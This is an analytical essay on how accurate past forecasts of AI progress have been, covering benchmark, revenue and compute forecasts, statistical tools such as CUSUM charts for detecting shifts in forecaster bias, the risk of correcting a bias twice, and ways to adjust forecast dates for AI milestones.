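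Some of the boldest forecasters overestimated progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research within two years. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about a year and a half. The 65% is an average across categories, used because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%.

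Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecasts for 2026 were too low, but she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey. The exception was FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She notes in Planned Obsolescence that she was too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the reverse of what people usually believe about forecasters.

### Computing power, money and practical use

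The Metaculus tournament covered more kinds of question than the others. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compares each outcome with the crowd's forecast distribution, after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles. Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence that the spread was uneven.

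But errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant.

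Prieto suspects that some of the overestimated measures have little to do with AI. Some questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about how many papers would appear within about six months, a number that may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of research.

Earlier Metaculus forecasts don't show a general underestimate either. Prieto found no bias in forecasts on 34 resolved questions from a series that began in late 2019. He also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

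Forecasts of spending have erred in both directions. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100–180 million, according to Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence. The State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own annual predictions, forecast in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It took longer than a year, but someone has since spent that much, so the tournament's figure for 2030 is already too low by a factor of more than five.

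The median revenue forecast in the AI Digest survey was too low by a factor of two, partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. That figure, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the error, and faster growth than forecast accounts for the rest.

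Forecasts about practical tasks have erred in different directions depending on the kind of task. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. In a second survey, in mid-2022, researchers predicted that some language tasks were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months of the survey.

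Forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own fields, as well as from knowledge.

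Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so they are not a reason to assume no change in AI. On MATH, the no-change rule would have forecast a score of about 50% for 2024, but AI systems had already exceeded that by almost 20 points in mid-2023.

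### Forecasts for 2026 so far

Most forecasts for 2026, including those in AI Digest's new survey, have no final score yet. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra provisionally assessed ten predictions she had made in January. She had given AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones.

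By mid-August, AI systems had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and Cotra thought they could probably do a third, making a simple visual novel. She had found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party or making a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, she judged that AI had achieved only the mathematics research, at least in spirit. She had expected AI to achieve four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so with more than four months left, it was about one easier task short.

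Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. She cautioned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

How easily a task can be checked may explain much of the pattern. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having expected AI time horizons to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. Those horizons now seem to be about 20 times as long. On typical tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a third to half as long as on METR's.

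Other results for 2026 also differ by forecaster. By 8 May, AI had nearly reached an expert panel's median time-horizon forecasts for the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was still slower than in *AI 2027*, at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and named public awareness of AI as the scenario's largest error. A member of the team wrote in a reply to the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

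### Weaknesses of the record

Counting the questions greatly overstates the amount of evidence. One model, Minerva, accounted for most of the forecast error on MATH in 2022, and o3 raised the scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of the survey's benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the five forecast errors are probably not independent. Surveying 421 forecasters instead of 40 makes the median forecast steadier but doesn't provide more outcomes to check it against.

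People also tend to remember the questions with surprising answers. Steinhardt's second review covered only MATH and MMLU, which he called the most notable of his four benchmarks. Forecasters had also underestimated these two the most, so estimating the bias from them alone gives a larger figure than the full contest supports. Developers also have a reason to train their models for a benchmark once it becomes famous, which adds to the problem.

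A benchmark's scale limits how far a forecast can err in each direction. The best score on record can't fall, so when forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH from a starting point of 6.9%, they could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified could be at most 12 points too low. Large underestimates are therefore most likely when a benchmark is new, and overestimates become easier as scores approach the ceiling. Log odds help compare errors at different score levels, but they don't remove these limits.

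Reporting probabilities only for events that happened makes forecasts look biased. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 40 milestones, about four will happen, and a list of only those four will show 10% forecasts for events that all occurred. The Olympiad question has a related flaw. It could be counted by mid-2025 only if AI won gold early, because a later win would have left the question open. The three benchmark questions are better evidence because they would have an answer whatever the scores were.

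The AI Digest survey avoided this problem by publishing the results for every question. Its median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65% that AI would reach higher risk levels in three areas of OpenAI's safety framework, and it did so in all three. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, this would happen about 12% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

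Records of hits and misses are even less useful. The State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and graded 33 of them right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. It says that the misses were more often wrong about timing than direction, and the examples it gives are events that happened after the deadline. But this format can't reveal underestimates, because a prediction counts as right however far the outcome exceeds it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a separate record for each type of forecaster. These tournaments would produce more usable errors, though the additional errors might not be independent.

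### Which errors have kept the same sign

| Type of question | Forecasts made before 2023 | Forecasts for 2025 | Forecasts for 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Mostly too low, some by a wide margin | Survey about right on average, boldest forecasters too high | Panel and Cotra too low on time horizons |
| Computing power and number of papers | Too high on Metaculus | *AI 2027* mostly right on computing power | No clear result |
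| AI companies' revenue | No comparable forecasts | Too low | *AI 2027* too low |
| Public concern about AI | No comparable forecasts | Too high | *AI 2027* too high |
| Practical tasks | Too low for language, too high for games and robotics | No comparable forecasts | Too low for mathematics, about right for logistics |

Only forecasts of revenue and public concern have erred in the same direction in every period with data, and each record covers less than two years. Benchmark forecasts have the longest record, but their errors shrank from +1.9 in log-odds for MATH in 2022 to an average of about +0.3 in the survey for 2025, which had a different group of forecasters. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would have made the forecasts of public concern and most of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 less accurate.

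## How can one tell that a forecaster's bias has changed?

A correction based on the benchmark forecasts of 2021 and 2022 would have pushed the AI Digest survey's forecasts for 2025 far too high. Anyone who uses a correction therefore needs a way to notice when the bias has changed. A weather service knows when it upgraded its model, but a forecaster's bias changes without any announcement. Most of the tools for detecting such a change come from factories and warehouses, where managers have long needed to know when a machine or a sales forecast has drifted.

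### Tracking signals

In 1964 D. W. Trigg proposed a *tracking signal* for sales forecasts. It is the ratio E/M, which the forecaster updates after each new error e:

E = αe + (1 − α) × previous E

M = α|e| + (1 − α) × previous M

A forecaster can check whether a known bias has changed by subtracting it from each error and computing a tracking signal from the results. The signal is E/M, where E is a running average of these adjusted errors and M is a running average of their absolute sizes. It stays near 0 when the adjusted errors fall on both sides, and moves towards 1 or −1 during a long run on one side. *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* treats errors as nonrandom once the signal's absolute value passes 0.5 with an α of 0.1, or 0.74 with an α of 0.2, where α is the weight that each running average gives to the newest error.

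Trigg's signal can miss a change when the forecaster adapts. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, simulated sales that suddenly rose by one standard deviation. The forecasting formula moved each forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. With a fraction of 0.1, the signal (with an α of 0.1) took about 13 periods on average to detect the rise. With a fraction of 0.3, it took about 41, because the errors shrank so quickly that the signal often fell back before reaching its limit. A plain running total of the errors, divided by M, took about eight periods in both cases. Gardner set the limits so that each method gave a false alarm about once in 100 periods.

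*Dominant tracking signals* (1988) uses different measures of performance and reaches the opposite conclusion, that Trigg's signal is substantially better than the plain total. It also warns that published limits can give false-alarm rates very different from the stated ones. A forecaster should therefore simulate the false-alarm rate for their own kind of record instead of using a published limit.

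### The cumulative sum chart

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, improves on the plain total by ignoring small deviations. Let y be the latest error minus the usual bias, divided by the spread. The chart tracks

C = max(0, previous C + y − k),

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, watches for a shift in the other direction. The *allowance* k is usually half the shift that the forecaster wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice detects a shift of that size sooner on average than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate.

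Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 4. Suppose a forecaster usually underestimates a benchmark score by 5 percentage points, with a spread of 10, and the bias then rises to 15.

| Year | Error (points) | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 21 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 19 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 16 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 23 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

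The alarm comes in the eighth year, which is typical. The tables in *XCHART Statement*, part of the manual for the statistical software SAS, give an average delay of 8.4 observations for a shift of one spread, or about eight years for a forecaster with one independent result a year.

Asking more questions each year helps less when their errors are correlated. Ten independent questions a year would reduce the average delay in detecting a change to less than a year. But if the ten errors in each year have a correlation of 0.5, their average varies only a little less than a single error, and a chart of the yearly averages would still need more than five years to detect the change.

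Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The table gives averages for a chart that detects shifts in either direction, with an allowance of 0.5.

| Threshold | Delay, shift of half a spread | Delay, one spread | Delay, two spreads | Observations between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 59 |
| 4 | 26.6 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 168 |
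| 5 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 465 |

With one error a year, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every 168 years, which is needlessly cautious if an alarm only leads someone to review the correction. A threshold of 2 is more sensible for annual forecasts. Even with that threshold, detecting a shift of one spread takes more than four years, nearly as long as the record of AI forecasting contests since 2021.

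These figures also assume that the forecaster knows the usual bias and spread. A bias estimated from eight independent errors is off by at least a quarter of the spread about half the time. At a threshold of 4, an estimate off by a quarter of the spread would by itself cut the time between false alarms from 168 observations to 74.

If there is a specific reason to suspect a change, such as a forecaster's new method, the chart can start at half the threshold instead of zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that with a threshold of 5, this head start cuts the delay in detecting a one-spread shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430. The head start helps much less if the shift comes later.

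### Long windows and fresh ones

A forecaster can also track the bias directly, with an average of the latest errors or a *discounted average*, which gives older errors steadily less weight. The discounted average is the Kalman filter with a fixed gain. With a gain of 0.2, it is about as precise as a plain average of nine errors. When it and the CUSUM chart are both set to give a false alarm every 465 observations, it detects a shift of one spread after an average of 10.4 observations, almost exactly as fast as the chart.

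The length of the window matters more than the type of average. Suppose a forecaster has ten annual errors, and the bias changed two years ago. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated bias, in units of the squared spread.

| Errors averaged | Bias changed by half a spread | Bias changed by one spread |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Latest five | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Latest two | 0.50 | 0.50 |

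Averaging only the two errors made since the change is better than averaging all ten if the bias changed by more than about 0.8 spreads. Averaging the latest five is nearly as good as the better of those two choices in both columns, so it suits a forecaster who doesn't know how large the change was.

### Tests for unstable periods

Economists have developed tests for judging a whole record in hindsight. In 2009 Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed one for *forecast breakdown*, which occurs when a model does significantly worse on new data than on the data used to fit it. They found a breakdown in forecasts that predicted American inflation from unemployment. One can make the same comparison for a correction rule, but a correction normally fits new errors less well than the errors it was estimated from, even if the bias hasn't changed. The test also doesn't show which way the errors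 have shifted, and a wider spread of errors can cause a breakdown without any change in bias.

Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan proposed a direct test for bias in 2016. It runs a rationality test, such as the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, on one stretch of the record after another and takes the strongest result. The critical value is higher than usual because the strongest of many results will often look significant by chance. The test can reveal biases that cancel out over the full period, but each stretch needs enough errors for its own regression. The result may also come too late to use, as Croushore found with inflation forecasts.

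### Intervals that widen after a miss

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the width of a forecast's interval without first deciding whether anything has changed. Suppose the intervals should miss 10% of outcomes. The forecaster bases each interval on the sizes of past errors and adjusts the intended miss rate a after every result:

new a = a + γ(0.10 − miss),

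where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a step size γ of 0.05, one miss lowers a from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each hit then raises it by half a point, so nine hits undo one miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target in the long run, however the outcomes behave. In this example, the share over T forecasts is within 0.95/(0.05T) of the 10% target. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target therefore takes 380 forecasts, and with ten forecasts the bound is too wide to rule out any miss rate. With a short record, the method can also produce an infinitely wide interval. After one miss, the next interval should contain 94.5% of outcomes, but the largest of ten past errors supports only about 91%. A finite interval would require at least 18 past errors.

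The usual version also widens the interval equally on both sides. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, the interval will eventually contain the outcomes, but its centre will still be too low.

### Has the forecaster changed, or AI progress?

An alarm shows that the errors have changed, but not why. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, an early paper on sales forecasting, uses the chart to detect both changes in customer demand and forecasting systems that are no longer adequate. One way to tell these apart is to run a fixed rule, such as a trend with a set doubling time, on the same questions as the forecaster. If the rule's errors change too, the pace of progress has probably changed, whereas if only the forecaster's errors change, the forecaster has probably changed.

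Ajeya Cotra's record shows how quickly errors can change direction. Her forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that in earlier years she felt she had made the opposite mistake, though she hadn't registered clear predictions. She then made a time-horizon forecast for 2026 and within two months considered it much too low. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Correcting for her 2025 benchmark errors would have lowered her 2026 forecasts and made them worse.

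Her method explains at least part of the low time-horizon forecast. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she mostly left out the faster pace of 2025 because her rule of thumb of two doublings a year came to mind more easily. At the 2025 pace, the horizon would have been about eight hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. That is within the wide range of METR's estimate for the model, so her forecast could look low even if progress did not speed up again.

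But it isn't clear that Cotra became more cautious. Her overestimates for 2025 were mostly of benchmark scores, while her underestimates for 2026 concern time horizons and practical tasks, and her bias may differ between the two kinds of question. The errors within each year also share causes, so the record contains little more than two independent observations. Two errors would trigger a CUSUM alarm at a threshold of 4 only if they averaged more than 2.5 spreads from the usual bias.

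### A break in pretraining loss

There is more direct evidence that AI development itself changed in 2026. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 models in that record, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

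How long the faster pace will last depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed gains then arrived together. If so, the average over the whole period may be a better guide to the future than the recent pace. The two rates imply an average fall of roughly 0.05 a year, which is about twice the old pace and a third of the new one.

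The measurements may also be imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have adjusted for a change in how its models split text into units. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could make the earlier decline look slower than it was but wouldn't explain the fall since February 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the shape of the curve could be an artefact but probably isn't.

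Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, so someone who watches only loss can miss an acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Yet Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

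Loss data can reveal a change within months, while a record of annual forecasts may take years. A sudden break in the loss data is a good reason to widen intervals and give old errors less weight. It doesn't show how much to add to a forecast, because no long record links changes in loss to forecast errors. Forecasters can also see the same data and may already have raised their forecasts in response.

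## What if forecasters have already adjusted for their known bias?

A forecaster who learns that their past forecasts were too low will probably raise the next one. An analyst who then applies a correction estimated from the old errors adjusts for the same bias a second time, which is *double correction*. This mistake is easy to make because, as Han and Budescu note, users can recalibrate a forecast without involving the forecaster. They may never find out whether the forecaster has already adjusted it.

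### How far a double correction overshoots

Suppose a forecaster's predictions used to be too low by a factor of 2, and the forecaster has since removed 70% of this bias on a logarithmic scale. The predictions are now too low by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23. An analyst who still multiplies them by 2 makes them too high by a factor of about 1.62. If the outcome is 100 hours, the forecaster would once have predicted 50 and now predicts 81, and the analyst's correction raises this to 162.

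| Share of bias already removed | New forecast | After multiplying by 2 | After multiplying by 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Too low by a factor of 2 | Correct | Too low by 1.41 |
| 30% | Too low by 1.62 | Too high by 1.23 | Too low by 1.15 |
| 50% | Too low by 1.41 | Too high by 1.41 | Correct |
| 70% | Too low by 1.23 | Too high by 1.62 | Too high by 1.15 |
| All | Correct | Too high by 2 | Too high by 1.41 |

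The old correction helps only if the forecaster has removed less than half of the bias. An analyst who doesn't know how much the forecaster has removed can apply half the correction on the logarithmic scale, which means multiplying by 1.41 instead of 2. The systematic error is then at most a factor of 1.41 in either direction.

Random errors make it harder to choose a correction. In the earlier example with eight independent past errors, a bias of 0.4 and a spread of 0.6, full correction reduced the expected squared error from 0.52 to 0.41. If the forecaster has already removed 70% of the bias, the expected squared error is 0.37 without further correction, and full correction raises it to 0.48.

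Readers may adjust forecasts too. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, cite experiments by Shlomi and Wallsten (2010) in which people could tell how well others used probabilities and could correct an adviser's miscalibrated probabilities in their heads. An organisation that publishes corrected forecasts should therefore say so, or its readers may correct them again.

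### Have AI forecasters adjusted?

Javier Prieto's 2023 analysis found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked him how likely they were to do so again on a similar number of new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that the past underestimates reflected a real bias, but gave no figure for new questions. He expected that forecasters had already become more bullish to some extent, and said he certainly had. He didn't expect a slowdown in AI to shrink the errors. He also thought the largest errors about computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips, so the bias in those forecasts might not last either.

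Prieto was stating what he expected, and the only confirmed case was his own. Later evidence comes from a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, years after Steinhardt published the large underestimates of 2022. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

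Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The same panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires greater reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine tenths of the growth the experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

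The panel had come to expect a greater long-term impact from AI, but it may not have corrected its benchmark forecasts. Nobody can check the impact ratings until 2040, and someone can expect AI to transform society without expecting a rapid rise in one measure over eight months.

The time-horizon forecasts show little sign of an upward adjustment. The time horizon would have to double every 216 days to grow from 1.5 hours to the experts' median by the end of December, and every 209 days to reach the superforecasters' median. METR's long-run trend for 50% horizons, from 2019 to 2025, is a doubling every 212 days. Metavert reports that METR's current fit to models released since 2023 gives a doubling every 129 days, which would have implied 5.9 hours by the end of the year. Both medians were therefore close to the long-run trend, although the recent trend was much faster.

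Some panelists may still have adjusted their forecasts. A person whose first estimate was 2.5 hours might have raised it to 3.4 after remembering past underestimates, but the survey recorded only the final number. A single jump caused by a single model also can't show how much bias remains, because even an unbiased median is too low half the time.

We may never be able to measure this error properly, because METR's tasks are too easy for the newest models. According to Metavert, METR had published no 80% figure for newer frontier models by October. If 3.1 hours remained the highest official 80% figure at the end of the year, the forecast would appear slightly too high, even though models had kept improving.

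Other forecasters have revised their views in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster became less confident that AI would soon automate AI research, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress they had thought plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the other way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They had already expected fast progress, but were still surprised by how much AI was speeding up AI development. A correction estimated before either revision would be out of date afterwards.

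### When planners know that an uplift will follow

Planners of large projects often know that someone will raise their cost estimates, and they may add their own allowance first. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* therefore tells users to apply its percentages only to the base cost, never to an estimate that already includes a contingency. A railway with a base cost of £100 million and the 50% uplift, which is 19%, gets a budget of £119 million. If the planner has already added 20%, applying the uplift to the larger figure gives about £143 million.

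For Edinburgh's Line 2, Arup applied the 40% uplift to the base cost, which gave £357 million. Applying it to the promoter's total, which already included an allowance for risk, would have counted risk twice and given £448 million.

Planners may instead lower their estimates. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, cites a warning by Jenner that planners could become much more optimistic once they know that an adjustment will follow. Suppose a planner believes that ministers will reject any railway costing more than £100 million, and expects a 40% uplift. The planner can submit an estimate of £71 million, which the uplift raises to just under £100 million. If the railway then costs £140 million, it overruns its budget by about 40%, as it might have done before uplifts existed.

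Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree about how serious this problem is. According to Park, Flyvbjerg sees little potential for reference class forecasting when political incentives are the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman thinks it can still help if an independent agency checks the forecast, because the method builds the estimate directly from past results. Kahneman's argument is stronger for a forecast based on what similar railways cost per kilometre than for a percentage uplift. The uplift multiplies the planner's own figure, so a planner who lowers that figure also lowers the result.

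Park's data provide some evidence that planners did not cancel out the uplifts. Overruns on large British projects averaged 38% before the government required reference class forecasting and 5% on the 39 later projects that Park studied. If planners had cancelled out the uplifts, overruns should have stayed near 38%. But if Park measured the later overruns from uplifted budgets, an average uplift of about 31% would explain the whole fall without any improvement in the underlying estimates. The two groups also contained different projects, and Park took the earlier figure from a Treasury review because the government no longer held the original records.

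HS2, a British high-speed railway, is a less encouraging case. Its costs far exceeded even the upper bounds of the adjusted estimates, according to an analysis on a London School of Economics blog. The analysis recommends larger uplifts and limiting officials' choice of uplift to a range of ten percentage points. A wide range lets officials reduce the correction without changing the base estimate.

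### When the correction changes the outcome

Builders tend to spend whatever reserve they have, so a larger budget can also increase what a project costs. Suppose a railway's cost is £70 million plus half its budget. A budget of £100 million leads to a cost of £120 million. If an analyst sees the £20 million overrun and raises the next budget to £120 million, the cost rises to £130 million, which is still over budget. The budget matches the cost only at £140 million, which is £20 million more than the railway cost under the original budget.

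Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under fairly general conditions a public prediction can come true even if people believe it and react to it. If the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, and both stay within fixed limits, at least one prediction leads to exactly the outcome it describes, as the budget of 140 does.

Later work disagrees on how widely this holds. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction can be relied on only if it uses a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* uses newer methods to prove that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events. Neither result means that adding the average past error will produce the right prediction.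 In the railway example, the first correction moves the forecast only halfway there.

This probably matters less for AI surveys, since a panel's median influences AI companies far less than a budget influences builders. It could matter for a company's internal forecast, which its engineers may treat as a target.

A correction can also distort the record used to estimate the next correction. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) describes an entrepreneur choosing among projects whose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose each project costs 0.4, and her estimate of its revenue is exactly right 60% of the time and a random number otherwise. Her estimates are unbiased across all projects, but she learns the revenue only of the projects she carries out, which are the ones with high estimates.

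If she accepts every project with an estimate above 0.4, the estimates of the accepted projects are too high by 0.08 on average. She subtracts 0.08 from new estimates and so rejects more projects. The projects she still accepts have higher original estimates, which are too high by 0.096 on average. The correction settles at 0.1, and she keeps rejecting projects that would have been profitable on average. Organisers of AI forecasting contests can avoid this problem by scoring every question, whether or not anyone acted on the forecast.

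### Separating the adjustment from the forecast

The most direct remedy is to record the unadjusted forecast separately, as planners do with the base cost. If that hasn't been done, an analyst can ask what adjustment the forecaster made and remove it before applying their own. For example, Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 in Planned Obsolescence gave both the trend's figure of about 20 hours and her own median of 24. An analyst who knew that forecasts from this trend were usually too low by a factor of 2 should double the 20 hours, not the 24.

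In her case, a double correction would have done little harm. If the true figure is 100 hours, roughly her revised guess, her adjustment removed only about 11% of the error on a logarithmic scale. This calculation is possible only because she wrote down her starting number. Many forecasters don't have one, and someone who has followed AI closely for years may not know what they would have predicted without the surprises. Forecasters asked for an unadjusted figure could also game it, just as planners could when asked for a base cost.

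Another option is to estimate the bias only from forecasts made after the old errors became widely known. This excludes outdated errors but leaves few others. In the first example, the remaining factor of 1.23 is a bias of 0.21 in natural logarithms. If individual errors have a spread of 0.6, correcting by their full average helps only with nine or more independent errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 because of shared causes that won't affect the next forecast, the correction needs 45 errors to help. By the time that many have accumulated, the forecasters may have removed the rest of the bias themselves.

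Kadane and Fischhoff would rather help people make better forecasts, through prompt and clear feedback, than correct the forecasts afterwards. They prove that correcting a consistent set of probabilities with a rule based only on the stated probability makes the set inconsistent. For example, if a forecaster divides the possible benchmark scores into ten equally likely ranges, and the rule raises every 10% to 18%, the total becomes 180%. A rule that raises the probabilities of high scores and lowers those of low scores avoids this problem.

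Recalibration works only under the conditions in which the original bias was measured. Feedback to forecasters changes those conditions, so the more effective the feedback is, the sooner their old record becomes useless for correcting new forecasts.

An analyst can avoid correcting twice for the same bias by correcting an AI system's forecasts instead of a person's. The analyst can save one version of the system, keep its instructions fixed, and estimate its bias from questions whose answers became known after its training data ends. The training data may include articles about past underestimates, so the system may already make some allowance for them. This allowance does no harm, because it affects both the errors in the record and the next forecast.

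The drawback of a frozen model is that its training data on AI become more outdated over time, which may increase its bias. Giving it recent news would help, but the news may include forecasts that people have already adjusted.

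## How should forecast dates for AI milestones be corrected?

Forecasters usually predict when an AI milestone will happen by giving a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, is typical. At one point the crowd's median was April 2026, with a 25% chance of a date before February 2025, a 25% chance of one after March 2028, and a 0.8% chance of one after 2099.

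In a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, the later quartile is further from the median than the earlier one because the event can't arrive before the forecast is made but can be delayed indefinitely. A correction therefore has to adjust the late dates and the chance that the event never happens, as well as the median. Errors are also harder to collect for dates than for benchmark scores. The error in a date forecast is known only once the event has happened, whereas a score forecast for the end of 2025 can be checked on that day, whatever the score.

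### Three ways to move a distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 1.5 years, 25% within 3, 50% within 6, and 75% within 18, with a 10% chance that it never arrives.

A *date shift* moves every date by the same number of years. *Time-scaling* multiplies the time between the forecast and each date by a factor. *Percentile remapping* uses the record of where past outcomes fell in the forecaster's distributions. If F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by date t, the corrected probability is

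G(F(t)),

where G(u) is the share of past events that had arrived by the date to which the forecaster gave probability u. In the table, G triples the odds of arrival by each date, so the old 25% date becomes the new median.

| Correction | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 6 years | 18 years | 10% |
| Shift 2 years earlier | 1 year | 4 years | 16 years | 10% |
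| Multiply the time by 2/3 | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years | 10% |
| Triple the odds of arrival by each date | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years | 4% |

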